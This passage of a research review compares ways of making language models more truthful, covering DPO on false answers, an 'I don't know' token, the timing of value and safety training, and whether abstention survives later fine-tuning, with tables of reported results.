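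To find the false answers, they have the model list its most probable answers to many questions of one type and collect the ones that keep coming up. They then apply DPO to pairs of a true answer $o_w$ and a false one $o_l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_l \mid x)}\right)$$

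Here $x$ is the question, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can lower it by making the false answer rarer without making the true one any more common. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary next-token loss on the true answer. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, shows why both parts matter:

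| Base model | Before | Next-token loss only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 50.2% |

These gains are large, but the models trained on PopQA's own facts, and Liu and colleagues describe no separate set of test questions. The experiment therefore shows that models can store rare facts well this way, but not whether they become less likely to invent answers about anything else. The training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 71.8% to 66.1% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 83.6% to 81.0% on school maths, though its score rose slightly on harder maths.

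Liu and colleagues argue that this training should come before post-training, because a model's knowledge becomes more rigid afterwards. Their own comparison supports this only weakly. On PopQA, the method improved the base version of Qwen3-4B by 24.6 percentage points and the post-trained version by 22.5.

### A token for "I don't know"

Liu and colleagues also object that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only conceals its errors. But a model can do no better than express doubt about a fact missing from its training text. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) built this expression of doubt into next-token prediction by adding an "I don't know" (IDK) token to the model's vocabulary.

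In ordinary training, the target gives a probability of 1 to the token that actually comes next. In the new version, whenever the model's favourite token is wrong, some of the target moves to the IDK token. The share that moves is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{actual token})}{\max_i p(i)}\right)$$

Suppose a text gives someone's year of birth as 1871. If the model gives "1871" a probability of 0.1 and its top prediction, "1869", a probability of 0.4, then $\lambda = 0.375$. The target becomes 62.5% for "1871" and 37.5% for IDK, so the model learns both the right year and to express doubt. When its top prediction is right, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages IDK.

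Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way on a billion tokens of general text, with no labelled questions. They compared it with two methods that leave the model unchanged. One accepts an answer only if the model gives its first token a high enough probability. The other samples several answers and accepts one only if more than half agree in meaning. Their precision and recall figures imply these results per 100 questions:

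| Method | PopQA: right | PopQA: wrong | Trivia: right | Trivia: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5 | 64.5 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| Probability cutoff | 20.6 | 11.3 | 41.1 | 17.3 |
| Agreement between samples | 20.4 | 9.3 | 52.5 | 24.1 |
| IDK training | 20.5 | 5.7 | 52.0 | 19.7 |

On trivia, the IDK token removed more than half of the wrong answers without losing any right ones. On PopQA, it removed over 90% of the wrong answers but also lost 15 right ones. Checking whether samples agreed removed nearly as many errors on PopQA without training, which suggests that the original model already contained most of the information about its uncertainty. The new token mainly lets a model express that uncertainty in a single answer.

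This kind of doubt is about which word comes next, not whether a statement is true. If most pages repeat a myth and the model correctly predicts its next word, $\lambda$ is zero and the model learns no doubt. The model also learns doubt where several words would do equally well, so Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names. They had to ignore the IDK token when the model wrote summaries, and the summaries were slightly worse than before. In the two smallest models they tried, with 70 and 160 million parameters, training became unstable and the models lost much of their ability to predict text.

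Cohen and colleagues propose using the IDK token from the beginning of pretraining, but they haven't tried it. It would be expensive, and the method relies on a model whose probabilities are already roughly calibrated. Early in pretraining, a model gets most tokens wrong, so the loss could train it to predict IDK almost everywhere.

### What survives later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant for a particular subject. Minder and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning their five versions on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. All five then did worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, but the two that had seen reflections from the start still scored higher than the others. Some of the drop came from the format, because the models no longer answered with a single letter as reliably. When prompts led into the answer in a full sentence, the early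 version scored about 55% on the constitution questions, compared with 40% under the usual prompt.

Starting early gave no clear protection against harmful requests. Before the chemistry training, about 2% of plainly worded harmful requests succeeded, and afterwards between 20% and 60% did, depending on the version. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry material brought the rate back to about 2% in every version and restored most of the lost value scores. A developer who controls the later training may therefore be able to keep late-trained behaviour with fairly little extra training. Starting early takes more computing, since writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as training the larger model.

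The start of pretraining may not be the best time to intervene. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data and the safety measures fixed and introduced the measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the most robust models, most clearly after further harmless fine-tuning. Starting at 0% worked better when the researchers steered the model towards safe answers as it wrote. Like most of the results from Minder and colleagues, these concern safety rather than truth.

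In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence on whether truthfulness added in post-training lasts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions all have answers. Afterwards, when the model couldn't answer a question, it said so much less often. Yet a probe on its activations could still separate answerable questions from ones with false premises, and even a probe trained before the fine-tuning worked well after it. About 60 training steps on examples of "I don't know" then restored much of the lost behaviour.

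Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express what it knows about its own limits, but not the knowledge itself. This fits the view that pretraining gives the model this knowledge and post-training connects it to an answer. But a question with a false premise may just look odd, and a probe that detects odd questions wouldn't necessarily detect an ordinary question about a birthday the model never learned.

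They also compared ways of repairing the model. Their own method looks for neurons that matter for admitting ignorance but not for the new task. If $s_{\text{idk}}$ and $s_{\text{task}}$ measure how strongly changes to a neuron affect the loss on each, the method picks neurons with a high value of

$$s_{\text{idk}} \log \frac{s_{\text{idk}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

It resets the ones that fine-tuning disturbed most to their earlier values, then adjusts them slightly to fit the rest of the network. The table averages five sets of questions and shows how much more often the model refused unanswerable questions than answerable ones:

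| Repair | Difference in refusal rates | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 points | 30.7% |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the fine-tuning | 6 points | 29.2% |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples afterwards | 33 points | 27.1% |
| DPO on "I don't know" examples afterwards | 37 points | 29.0% |
| Resetting neurons | 43 points | 30.3% |

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples barely improved the model's choice of which questions to refuse, so the quick recovery probably came largely from refusing more often overall. Mixing such examples into the fine-tuning made the model nearly indiscriminate in which questions it refused. The reminders that worked for Minder and colleagues' safety examples may therefore not work for abstention, where the right response depends on what the model knows.

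### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Training on false answers is a harsher test. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. In four of the five models, a probe could tell the two versions' activations apart almost perfectly from the first few layers on.

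This separation doesn't show that the second version still represented the truth while giving false answers, and Zolfaghari doesn't claim that it did. The probe did little better than chance on reworded questions, so it had probably learned features of the wording. Fine-tuning also left a trace that probes could detect regardless of what the training answers contained. Steering the model along the probe's direction gave no reliable evidence that this direction controlled the answers, partly because steering strongly enough to change them also made the text less fluent.

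The experiment therefore does not show whether a model that has learned to be truthful stays truthful after training on falsehoods. The experiment with old bird names, which Marks and colleagues discuss, suggests that the damage can spread to unrelated questions.

### The comparison nobody has made

There appears to be no published experiment that builds factual truthfulness into one model during pretraining, adds it to a matched model afterwards, and then fine-tunes both on the same new material. Tan et al., Liu et al. and Cohen et al. all trained finished base models to be more factual, and none tested whether the gains survived later fine-tuning on other subjects.

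Cohen and colleagues' loss would suit such an experiment, because it needs no labelled answers and works on any text. Researchers could introduce it at a different point in each model's pretraining, give all the models the same post-training, and then fine-tune each one on a new subject and, separately, on wrong answers. They would need to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after each step.

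A smaller study could begin now, because Minder and colleagues have released their models and many of the checkpoints. Asking the early and late versions for the birthdays of obscure people would show whether a model with a character that values truthfulness also answers "I don't know" when it hasn't learned the date.
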